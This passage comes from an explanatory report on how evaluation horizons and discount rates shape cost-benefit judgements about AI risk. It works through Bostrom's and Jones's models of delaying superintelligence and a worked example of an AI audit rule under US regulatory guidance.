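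## Worked example: delaying deployment

A longer evaluation horizon can favour either launching advanced AI immediately or waiting, depending on whose lives count and what would happen instead of an immediate launch. This is because delay postpones both the benefits and the dangers of advanced AI, and both could last for centuries. For safety research, by contrast, a longer horizon can only help the case, because the costs come early and the benefits late.

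### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously.

In the simplest version of the model, people launch superintelligence today or never. Without it, they have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, better medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and average remaining life rises to 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When the chance of failure is *p*, launching raises life expectancy if

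(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Most of those 1,400 years are far in the future, so the result depends heavily on the horizon. The next table, which is not in Bostrom's paper, keeps the paper's constant death rates (1/40 a year without superintelligence and 1/1,400 with it) but counts only the years people live before a chosen endpoint. At a constant death rate *m*, a person can expect to live (1 − e^(−mH))/m of the next *H* years.

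| Years counted | Expected years without launch | Expected years after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 11% |
| 20 | 15.7 | 19.9 | 21% |
| 40 | 25.3 | 39.4 | 36% |
| 100 | 36.7 | 96.5 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 715 | 94% |
| No limit | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |

A longer horizon favours launching here because the years of life people could lose come soon, while most of the years they could gain come later. Discounting has the same effect as a shorter horizon. With no endpoint, the highest acceptable risk is 69% at a discount rate of 1%, 44% at 3% and 26% at 7%.

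The long-horizon figures stay high even if the medical breakthrough is unlikely. Suppose a successful launch has only a 1 in 10 chance of extending life to 1,400 years, and otherwise lifespans don't change. The limit is then 77% if the analyst sets no endpoint, but less than 3% if the analyst counts only 20 years.

### Launching now or later

Few people who want to delay superintelligence want to give it up forever. Bostrom points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book calls for a global ban, seem to favour building it eventually. Most proposals therefore involve a choice between launching now and launching later at a lower risk.

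On the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, a simple formula shows how much safer the later launch must be. Suppose that value flows at a constant yearly rate *v*, but only after a successful launch, and that the analyst stops counting in year *H*. Launching now at risk *p* has an expected value of (1 − p)vH. Launching *D* years later at a lower risk *p′* has an expected value of (1 − p′)v(H − D). Delay is better when

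p − p′ > (1 − p) × D/(H − D).

For a ten-year delay and an initial risk of 10%, the risk has to fall by:

| Years counted | Cut needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0009 |

With a 100-year horizon, a ten-year delay takes up a tenth of the evaluation period, so it has to eliminate the entire risk to break even. With a million-year horizon, it only has to reduce the risk by about 1 in 100,000. The formula overstates the case for an early launch because it assigns no value to life before superintelligence.

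If the analyst uses a discount rate *r* instead of an endpoint, the necessary cut in risk is (1 − p)(e^(rD) − 1). For a ten-year delay, that is 0.9 percentage points at a rate of 0.1% and 9.5 points at 1%. At 3% it is 31 points, which is more than the whole risk, so the delay could not be worthwhile. A high discount rate therefore favours launching now over delaying, whereas in the launch-or-never model it favours not launching.

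Bostrom took the impersonal view in his earlier work. According to the new paper, Bostrom (2003) found that even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

The necessary cut in AI risk doesn't shrink towards zero if waiting exposes humanity to other dangers that superintelligence would end. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, the figure Stern used. A ten-year delay then has to lower the AI risk by at least 0.9 points, however long the horizon. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the AI risk by more than about 0.1 points, a rule similar to one that Bostrom attributes to Damon Binder. If the AI risk starts at 10% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 22 years, by which time the risk is just under 1%.

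### Why the horizon changes sides

The two calculations so far differ both in who counts and in what happens if people don't launch now. To separate these effects, the next table applies both moral views to the same choice between launching now at a 50% risk and launching in ten years at a lower risk. The first column of results uses Bostrom's death rates and includes the years people live before the launch. The second uses the impersonal formula.

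| Years counted | Cut needed if only existing people count | Cut needed if everyone counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 percentage points | 5.6 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 13 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 13 | 0.0005 |

Under Bostrom's assumptions, 22% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year wait, and each would miss the centuries of life that a successful launch could have brought. A longer horizon increases both that loss and the loss from a catastrophe. On the impersonal view, other people are born and enjoy those centuries instead, so the delay loses only ten years of value, while the loss from extinction keeps growing with the horizon.

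The disagreement is even greater at an initial risk of 10%. If only existing people count, no improvement in safety could justify waiting ten years, because more than twice as many of them would die during the wait as would be expected to die from an immediate launch. If everyone counts and the horizon is long, almost any improvement would justify the wait.

### The best delay for people now alive

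Bostrom's timing model lets people choose any launch date, still counting only those alive today. Safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and people should wait until the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r + ρ).

Here *m₀* and *m₁* are the death rates before and after launch, *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, and *ρ* is the discount rate. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year and there is no discounting, *p\** is about 19%. The best delay is then zero if the risk is already 5%, eight months if it is 20%, and 9.4 years if it is 50%.

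Fast safety progress shortens the best delay because the work is soon done. If half the risk disappears each year, the best delay is 3.9 years when the initial risk is 50%. Very slow progress can also favour launching at once, because people would die waiting for improvements that barely reduce the risk. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, immediate launch is best in the model even at an initial risk of 50%.

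Discounting can lengthen or shorten the delay, depending on how good life would be afterwards. The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Discount rate | Best delay if life after launch is as good as now | Best delay if it is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 7.7 |
| 3% | 11.3 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 5.7 |

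If superintelligence only makes life longer, its benefits come mainly in later centuries, and discounting shrinks them more than it shrinks the remaining decades of life that people risk by launching. People who discount the future should therefore wait until launching is safer. If superintelligence also makes life much better, part of the benefit begins at launch, and impatient people will want to launch sooner.

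The delays are too short because of how the model spreads deaths over time. A constant death rate of 1/40 a year implies that about 200 million of the world's 8 billion people die in the first year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most people alive today will die later than in the model, so fewer of them would die during a short delay.

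A more realistic assumption, used earlier, is that the number of today's people still alive falls in a straight line over 80 years. With 10% yearly safety progress and no discounting, this assumption raises the best delay from eight months to almost six years when the initial risk is 20%, and from 9.4 years to nearly 14 when it is 50%. The launch-or-never limit with no endpoint stays at 97% because it depends only on the average remaining lifespan, but the limit with a ten-year horizon falls from 11% to 6%.

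The best launch date also differs from person to person. By Bostrom's formula, again with 10% yearly progress and no discounting, someone who expects to live ten more years should accept a launch at a 48% risk, while someone who expects to live 60 more should wait until the risk is 13%. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

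### Pausing once the system exists

Safety researchers may learn fastest when they can study the system they want to make safe. Bostrom therefore also models a pause between building a system that could launch the new era and deploying it widely. This version of the model uses a 3% discount rate, assumes life afterwards is twice as good, and gives somewhat less weight to extra years for people who already have many.

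During the pause, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. If such a system existed today, the best pause would be:

| Risk when the system becomes available | Best pause |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years |

Bostrom concludes that a pause of months or a few years would often be best. But every pause in the table ends exactly when the assumed rate of safety progress drops. The model gives a good reason to pause while safety work is going unusually well. It can't show how long that period would last, because Bostrom chose the schedule of progress by judgement.

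Under the same model, faster development before the pause can be better. Suppose the system would normally arrive in ten years, safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then, and the risk today is 20%. If people could have the system immediately, the best plan would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom summarises this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy is risky if competition or commercial pressure would prevent the pause.

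Testing makes a fixed launch date less useful. In another version of the model, people do not know at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between, and they learn more from repeated safety tests. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk slightly. Both outcomes are improvements by the model's standard, because people launch sooner when tests go well and later when they go badly. The tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results.

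### Faster growth as the reward

Higher incomes are a weaker reason than longer lives to accept a risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that people can run for as long as they choose. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption as Jones measures it. Running the AI for another year adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% risk to life, so it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times consumption. How soon it reaches that value depends on the elasticity, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value.

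| Elasticity | Time to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six times, so they should never turn the AI on.

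The evaluation horizon makes no difference in this model. Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive immediately, and that consumption then stays constant. Gains and losses are therefore in the same proportion in every later year, so counting more years doesn't change the best choice.

In a richer version, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt AI, and growth then rises permanently from 2% to 10%. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, with and without medical advances that halve the death rate:

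| Elasticity | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With an elasticity of 2 or 3, consumption can raise welfare only up to a ceiling. Without medical advances, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% or 2.6%, respectively. The gains from longer life aren't limited by that ceiling. In slides from 2025, Jones summarised the published paper's results as an acceptable risk of 33% with log utility, 2% or less with an elasticity of 2 or 3, and about 25% if AI halves mortality.

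That last figure holds even if society gives future generations nearly full weight. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) explains why. The published version separates society's discount rate for later generations from individuals' discount rate for their own future. Someone with a 1% yearly chance of dying who also discounts at 1% values the rest of life at 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Giving up a certain 50 years for a chance at 67 is worthwhile if the risk of getting nothing is below 1 − 50/67, or about 25%.

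Each later generation would gain the same proportion of extra life and face the same chance of never existing, so the number of generations cancels out. The 2023 version used a single discount rate and a fixed birth rate, so lower mortality made the population grow faster forever. With very little discounting, it therefore supported accepting risks above 90%.

The 25% result still compares launching now with never launching. If society could get the same medical advances ten years later at a 24% risk, the impersonal formula would favour waiting at any horizon beyond about 760 years. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still fall, and says calculations like these apply once it can't fall further.

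Houlden extends the model to a six-month pause. AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%, and the economy grows at 2% in the meantime. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption loses value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. At best, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. In the unfavourable cases, it lowers that value by around 0.4%. (Houlden also calculated the best length of pause, but found an error in 2025. The corrected code supports a pause in some additional settings.)

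### What the models leave out

Bostrom and Jones both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. An individual's chance of dying is the same either way, but Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse and would therefore accept less risk. If the two were equivalent, Bostrom's 97% limit would also justify killing 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has reason to think a 97% risk of extinction is worse than killing 97% of people, because the survivors could have descendants.

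In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out what people want, including their wish for humanity to continue. Haggstrom doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and argues that launching superintelligence should require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

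Bostrom expects people's concern for their relatives to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents. But no opposing wish offsets a wish for humanity to survive. In reply to a similar objection online, Bostrom said the person-affecting view might be part of a more plausible moral view, but did not endorse it as the whole.

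Concern for humanity's future lowers the launch-or-never limit substantially only if that concern is strong, because the 1,400 years of life at stake are so many. If each person values human survival as much as 40 extra years of their own life, the limit falls only from 97% to 94%. If they value it as much as 1,000 extra years, the limit falls to 57%, and at 10,000 years it falls to 12%.

Whether people value a very long life in proportion to its length therefore matters more. Bostrom allows for diminishing value, using estimates from health research. Without discounting, the estimate used in the paper's main version lowers the limit only to about 93%. But those estimates come from choices about ordinary lifespans, and extending them to 1,400 years is speculative.

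Some people think little is lost when a person dies after a full life of about 70 years. On that view, living for centuries adds little and the best delay is much longer. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. The paper cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

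Ordinary medicine may also lengthen lives without superintelligence. If it lowered the death rate to 1/1,400 before the launch, far fewer people would die during a delay. For a system available today with a 50% risk, Bostrom's best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 years at a discount rate of 1.5%. Research on ageing is therefore a partial substitute for an early launch, although it would have to succeed within a few decades to help most people now alive.

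A commenter in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, an online discussion, objected that Jones overvalues dangerous options by ignoring the immense future that extinction would destroy. This is only partly fair, because Jones does consider very low discounting, which pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if there are no medical advances. A stronger objection is that the model doesn't let people wait for a safer launch, as someone who cares about the distant future would usually want to do.

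Stanford GSB Insights' *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024) reports that Jones cautions against treating his results as predictions or prescriptions. Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

### Pauses as policy

A real pause may not deliver the safety progress these models assume. Bostrom warns that it might come too early, drive work into secret or military programmes, or shift work to less careful countries. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could also advance explosively when it ends, which would make the later launch more dangerous than the earlier one.

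How likely these problems are depends on who imposes the pause. A company with a technical lead can use some of that lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends by itself when competitors catch up, but Bostrom puts current leads at only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, though an exemption for national security might move AI development into the military. An international ban could stop development from continuing in other countries, but it would need strict enforcement and might become permanent.

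The danger of a permanent ban weakens the long-horizon case for delay. Suppose a ten-year pause has a 5% chance of never ending, and that there is value only after a launch, as in the impersonal formula. If the initial risk is 10%, the pause has to lower it by at least 4.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, even if the analyst counts millions of years. If the pause were certain to end, a cut of less than 0.001 points would be enough. The difference between these thresholds is smaller for anyone who thinks a future without superintelligence would still be worth a lot.

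For a very short pause, the two moral views largely agree. Suppose a pause delays superintelligence by ten days and the initial risk is 20%. About 1.7 million people would die in that time, so the pause would have to lower the risk by about 0.02 percentage points to be worthwhile for existing people. The impersonal view with a 100-year horizon requires about the same reduction. Bostrom assumes a 70% yearly rate of safety progress at the start of a pause. At that rate, ten days would lower the risk by about 0.6 points, which is more than enough on either view.

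## Worked example: a modest AI regulation under official rules

Suppose a government makes the largest AI companies pay for independent safety audits, which cost $50 million a year for ten years. Suppose also that the audits lower the chance of a disaster in year 20 by one percentage point, and that the disaster would do $100 billion of damage. At the official US value of $11.8 million per death, that damage is equivalent to about 8,500 deaths. The disaster is far smaller than extinction, so the analyst can price it without deciding how much future generations count.

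### The calculation step by step

Companies pay for the audits at the end of each of the first ten years. At a discount rate of 3.5%, applied once a year, the costs have a present value of

50 × (1 − 1.035^(−10))/0.035 = 50 × 8.32 = $416 million.

The expected benefit is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, and it arrives in year 20. Its present value is

1,000 × 1.035^(−20) = 1,000 × 0.503 = $503 million.

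The rule therefore passes by $87 million. The next table repeats the calculation, in millions of dollars, at other official rates. The last column shows how late the disaster could come with the rule still passing.

| Discount rate | Where it comes from | Cost | Expected benefit | Latest disaster year for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Proposed UK rate for social insurance | 461 | 742 | 51 |
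| 2% | US guidance of 2023, since withdrawn | 449 | 673 | 40 |
| 3% | UK headline rate; lower US rate | 427 | 554 | 28 |
| 3.5% | Previous UK headline rate | 416 | 503 | 25 |
| 7% | Higher US rate | 351 | 258 | 15 |

The rule passes at any discount rate below about 4.8%. Without discounting, the benefit is twice the cost and arrives 14.5 years later on average, and money invested at 4.8% roughly doubles in that time.

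The 1.5% rate is hard to defend for this rule. The UK review proposed it for disasters that leave society much poorer, and $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of US GDP.

An analysis that stops in year 19 includes all the costs and none of the benefit, so the rule fails at every discount rate, including zero. At 3%, counting one more year turns a loss of $427 million into a gain of $127 million, and counting further years doesn't change the result.

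### Changing the date and the other assumptions

If the disaster would come in year 10, as the audits end, the rule passes by $157 million even at a 7% discount rate. If it would come in year 30, the rule fails by $15 million at 3% but passes by $103 million at 2%. If it would come in year 50, the rule passes only at 1.5%, by $14 million.

Nobody would know the date so precisely, so suppose instead that the audits lower the chance of disaster by 0.05 percentage points in each year from 11 to 30, which again adds up to one point. At a 3% discount rate the expected benefit is still $554 million, but the amount counted now grows gradually as the horizon lengthens. An evaluation that ends in year 20 counts only $317 million, too little to cover the costs. The break-even horizon is year 25 at a 3% rate and year 22 at 1.5%. At 7% the rule never breaks even, because the full benefit is worth only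 $269 million.

The assumed effect of the audits matters more than the choice among official discount rates. If the disaster is again assumed to occur in year 20, the audits have to cut its probability by 0.62 percentage points to break even at a 1.5% rate, 0.77 points at 3%, and 1.36 points at 7%. The highest requirement is about twice the lowest, while an estimate of what audits achieve could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the audits cut the risk by only 0.1 points, the rule's costs exceed its benefits even without discounting.

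Two other changes could bring the rule's benefits up to its costs at a 7% discount rate. The first is to count ordinary benefits. The rule would break even if the audits also prevented $13 million a year of everyday failures while they run. An analysis that stops before year 20 would need $50 million a year of such benefits to cover the rule's whole cost.

The second applies if the damage consists mainly of deaths. If the value of preventing a death rises by 2% a year as incomes grow, the expected benefit at 7% increases from $258 million to $384 million, and the rule passes.

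### Which guidance applies in the United States

US agencies follow Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the version in force, issued in 2003, agencies should report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The invented rule gains $127 million at 3% and loses $93 million at 7%.

The Circular gives some guidance on which rate to emphasise. The 3% rate approximates how people trade current consumption for future consumption, and suits rules that mainly affect consumers. The 7% rate approximates the average return on private capital, and suits rules that mainly displace investment. The agency can therefore emphasise the 3% result if AI companies pass the cost of audits on to customers. If the companies build fewer data centres instead, it has more reason to emphasise the 7% result.

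OMB's first guidelines recommended a 10% discount rate, which it lowered to 7% in 1992 (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). At 10%, the audits would cost $307 million for an expected benefit of $149 million.

The 2003 version requires the analysis to run long enough to include all significant benefits and costs, so an agency that knew about the year-20 disaster could not properly stop after ten years. For rules with important effects on future generations, agencies may add a calculation at a lower but positive discount rate. That would help little here, since most of the people protected in year 20 are already alive. It would matter more if the disaster did damage for a century.

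OMB replaced this guidance in November 2023. The new version used a 2% discount rate for the first 30 years, and the schedule in OMB (2023) stayed at 2.0% until 2079, then fell in steps to 1.1% by 2164. For a disaster in year 20, only the 2% rate would apply, and the audit rule would pass by $224 million.

The 2023 version also dealt with displaced investment more directly. Agencies could multiply costs that fall on investment by up to 1.2 and then discount everything at 2%. Even if the audits displaced investment dollar for dollar, their cost would rise only from $449 million to $539 million, still well below the benefit of $673 million. The 7% rate makes the rule look much worse because it also shrinks the benefit for every year of delay, even if the benefit has nothing to do with investment.

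The new version was stricter than the old one about where an analysis could end. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2023) notes that it explicitly told agencies not to stop before they had counted every effect that could influence the decision. Agencies could not use growing uncertainty to justify a shorter horizon. A footnote added that an agency assessing a rule to guard against a catastrophe might count the catastrophe's long-run effects on future generations as well as its effects on the immediate victims.

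Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the draft, objected that its proposed 1.7% rate was falsely precise. The figure also drew on years when the central bank had deliberately held interest rates down. Cordes preferred a default of about 3%, within a range that starts at 2% and ends at either 4% or 5%. The audit rule passes at 2%, 3% and 4% but fails narrowly at 5%, so the result still depends on which upper value is used. Cordes also warned that the shape of a declining schedule depends heavily on assumptions about uncertain future rates, and found little justification for the one in the draft.

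According to Febrizio and colleagues, the 2023 version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192 (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, Federal Register, 2025), directing OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one.

A separate document, Circular A-94, covers government spending, and OMB also updated it in 2023. Robinson (2025) notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the update was similar to the withdrawn version of A-4 but had not been withdrawn at the time of writing. A federal research programme and a federal audit rule aimed at the same AI risk could therefore fall under different discounting guidance.

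An analyst can also easily use the wrong federal discount rate. In March, OMB (2026) issued new rates under Circular A-94 for decisions such as whether to lease or buy. OMB states that these rates do not apply to regulatory analysis or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

### A second test that counts only costs

Executive Order 14192 also created a regulatory budget. An agency that issues a new rule must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, and savings from the repeals must offset the new rule's costs. Since fiscal year 2026, OMB has set a yearly limit on the total costs each agency can add, and it can set that limit below zero.

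Under OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), agencies enter only costs and cost savings in this account, not the benefits of regulation. They must leave out any effect they have traditionally treated as a benefit, such as lower medical bills from a safety rule. Likewise, an agency that repeals a safety rule records the money companies save but leaves out any extra accidents.

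Agencies must still assess benefits under the older Executive Order 12866, which allows a rule only if its benefits justify its costs. The audit rule therefore faces two tests, and its $1 billion expected benefit counts only in the benefit-cost test.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is the part of OMB that reviews regulations. Its *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* explains how the second test handles time. OIRA converts every cost and saving to an equivalent fixed yearly amount that continues forever, using a 7% discount rate. For example, a one-off saving of $200 million becomes $14 million a year, because $200 million invested at 7% would earn that much every year. That saving can't offset a rule that costs $200 million every year, because the rule's costs have a present value of $2.9 billion.

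The audit programme's ten years of costs have a present value of $351 million at 7%, equivalent to about $25 million a year forever. However, OIRA presumes that rules are permanent unless the agency gives a specific and credible reason to use another period. If the agency failed to show that the audits would end after ten years, the cost would be counted as $50 million a year forever, with a present value of $714 million.

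| Treatment of the audit rule | Present value of costs | Equivalent yearly cost | Benefits counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits end after ten years | $351 million | $25 million | None |
| Audits presumed permanent | $714 million | $50 million | None |

An endless horizon usually makes policies with distant benefits look better, but here it can only add to the cost of a rule because the benefits are missing from the calculation.

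OIRA argues that the discount rate matters less in this account than in a cost-benefit analysis. Safety benefits rarely come well before the costs of achieving them, so a high rate usually counts against safety rules. When an agency compares the costs of one rule with the savings from repealing another, either may come first, so OIRA reasons that a 7% rate favours neither.

That is reasonable for permanent rules that start at about the same time, but less convincing when an agency has to offset a temporary programme with permanent savings. At 3%, the ten years of audits would be equivalent to $13 million a year forever, about half the figure at 7%, so the 7% rate makes a temporary rule harder to offset.

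Postponing the audits would also make them look cheaper in the account, though it might leave too little time to prevent the disaster. OIRA discounts all amounts to 2024, so a permanent cost of $200 million a year counts as only $163 million a year if companies first bear it in 2027.

The second test covers regulations that OIRA classes as significant, which can include cheaper rules that raise new legal or policy issues, as an AI audit rule well might. But the order exempts rules that serve national or homeland security. To use this exemption, an agency has to show in its cost-benefit analysis that better security is the rule's main direct benefit. The agency and OIRA also have to agree that the case meets a further condition, for example that applying the order would be impracticable or against the public interest.

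Benefits can therefore matter indirectly, by helping to exempt a rule from the account. An exemption would be plausible for audits designed to stop people from using AI to attack power grids, but not for audits that mainly catch faulty products. An emergency or a deadline set by Congress usually gives the agency only more time to find offsetting savings. OMB may also exempt rules with trivial costs, but its example is a rule that costs $50,000 in total.

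### What assessments of real AI laws have counted

Official assessments of AI laws have mostly estimated compliance costs or the effect on public budgets. These figures are useful, but the calculation for the audit rule also needs a probability, a size and a date for the harm.

The European Commission published the most detailed early cost estimates when it proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. It expected that by 2025, a company supplying an average high-risk AI system worth about €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements. Checking that the system complied could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Organisations using such systems might also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

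The supplier's costs come to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. This helps show whether a typical supplier could afford to comply and whether small companies might struggle. But these are costs for one system at one date, so the choice of discount rate and evaluation horizon hardly affects them. The Commission described the main benefits, such as safer products and fewer violations of people's rights, mostly in words, so its cost figures can't show whether the Act's benefits exceed its costs.

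The 2021 figures are also of little use for assessing catastrophic risk. The 2021 proposal focused on uses of AI in areas such as recruitment, credit and medical devices. EU legislators added the obligations for the most capable general-purpose models later in the negotiations, so the Commission's original assessment did not evaluate them. The 2021 figures therefore don't include the cost of the EU's rules on catastrophic AI risk.

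Two US state laws signed in 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislative fiscal analyses of such bills estimate what the state will have to spend, usually over the next few years, on things like staff to receive reports and enforce the law. Companies' compliance costs and the value of preventing a disaster fall outside a state's budget unless they change the state's own spending or revenue.

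The size of the figure in a fiscal analysis is therefore not evidence of a law's cost to society or of whether the law is worthwhile. The lack of a dollar value for catastrophe also doesn't mean that legislators thought the risk was negligible. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

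That definition covers disasters of very different sizes. If the invented audits prevented a $1 billion disaster instead of a $100 billion one, the expected benefit at 3% would be only $5.5 million, against costs of $427 million. With the same one-point cut in risk, the disaster would have to do at least $77 billion of damage for the audits to break even. A cost-benefit analysis therefore requires an estimate of how far a catastrophe's damage might exceed the legal minimum.

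The US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 that developers of the largest models and computing clusters report regularly to the government. The proposal rested partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. As federal law requires for such requests, the proposal included an estimate of the hours companies would spend on the paperwork. That estimate shows whether the reporting is burdensome, but to judge whether it is worthwhile, the department would also need to estimate what officials would do with the reports and how much harm that would prevent.

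Missing benefit estimates are common outside AI too. Robinson cites OMB's annual reports to Congress as evidence that analyses of many major US regulations lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some don't quantify benefits at all. Robinson suggests that possible reasons include poor data, lack of time or training, weak enforcement by OMB, and worry that the results might undermine a policy the government favours. More detailed guidance would fix only some of these problems.

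The lack of data is the most serious obstacle for AI, because no agency has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate how much an audit lowers the risk. When such data are missing, Circular A-4 lets the agency calculate a break-even point instead. For the audit rule to break even at a 3% discount rate, ten years of audits would have to prevent the disaster in at least 1 of every 130 cases. Officials might still disagree about whether audits can achieve that.

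## Reporting the result and checking someone else's

Readers can't tell from a single net present value whether a policy's benefits arrive next year or next century. Suppose again, for example, that the audit rule costs $50 million a year for ten years and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points in each year from 11 to 30. The expected benefit is then $50 million a year for 20 years.

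### Making the endpoint visible

The analyst should first publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each year, so that readers can apply a different discount rate or end the evaluation in a different year. If the benefit is a small chance of preventing a large loss, the analyst should also give the probability and the size of the loss separately, because critics are most likely to dispute the probability.

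The next step is to plot the policy's net value against the last year counted. For the audit rule, the chart would include these points, in millions of dollars:

| Last year counted | Undiscounted | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −500 | −427 | −351 |
| 20 | 0 | −109 | −173 |
| 25 | +250 | +18 | −120 |
| 30 | +500 | +127 | −82 |

The analyst should then state the break-even horizon, which here is year 25 at 3%, with none at 7%. The net value of some policies crosses zero more than once. For example, a subsidy that speeds up AI deployment might recover its cost within five years and lose far more in year 15. The analyst should report every crossing, because the first one alone would make this subsidy look safe.

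In *Break-even year*, Brown, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira calculated a similar date for climate policy and found that it hardly depends on the cost of cutting emissions or the damage from warming. However, they studied an optimal policy, which would become stricter if the expected damage were larger. The date is much less stable for a fixed policy. If the audits worked half as well, the rule would never break even at 3%.

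Finally, the analyst should say which moral position the endpoint fits. For policies that save lives, about 80 years fits an analysis that counts only people now alive, about 200 years fits one that gives later generations less and less weight, and a million years or more fits the impersonal view. A much earlier endpoint fits none of these, because many people alive today will live past it. An analyst who stops after 20 or 30 years therefore needs a practical reason, such as that the policy's effects have ended by then. There is such a reason for the audit rule, but not for a measure against extinction.

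Analysts can also show the results by year of birth. *Economic disparity among generations under the Paris Agreement* (2021) does this for climate policy. People born before 1960 generally lose lifetime income, while those born after 1990 gain in most lower-income countries. In many higher-income countries, no age group gains. A similar breakdown would be useful for evaluating a delay to advanced AI, because older people have the most to lose from waiting.

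### One discount rate or several

Analysts often repeat a calculation at several discount rates to see whether the result changes. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2024) call this practice almost universal and argue against it. Freeman and Groom, who co-wrote the paper, gave the UK Treasury the same advice in 2026. They want analysts to use a single rate for any given date and level of risk, without testing others. The UK would then drop the extra calculation it does for very long projects, which leaves out pure time preference.

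Their argument starts from the fact that a present value is an expected value, an average over everything that might happen. The discount rate should already include uncertainty about future growth, as in Weitzman's averaging. An analyst who then repeats the calculation at a higher rate to be cautious counts the same risk twice.

Freeman and Groom accept that averaging can't resolve disagreements about ethics or method. They think the Treasury should settle those disagreements once for all projects, because individual analysts would settle them inconsistently. An official who learns that the audit rule gains $127 million at 3% and loses $82 million at 7% still has to decide which figure to use. Freeman and Groom looked for evidence that testing a result at different rates is useful in practice and found none.

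For projects that affect later generations, they would instead publish the undiscounted net benefits over time, so officials can discuss fairness separately. They still think varying other inputs is useful, because it shows which estimates need more work and how to improve a project's design.

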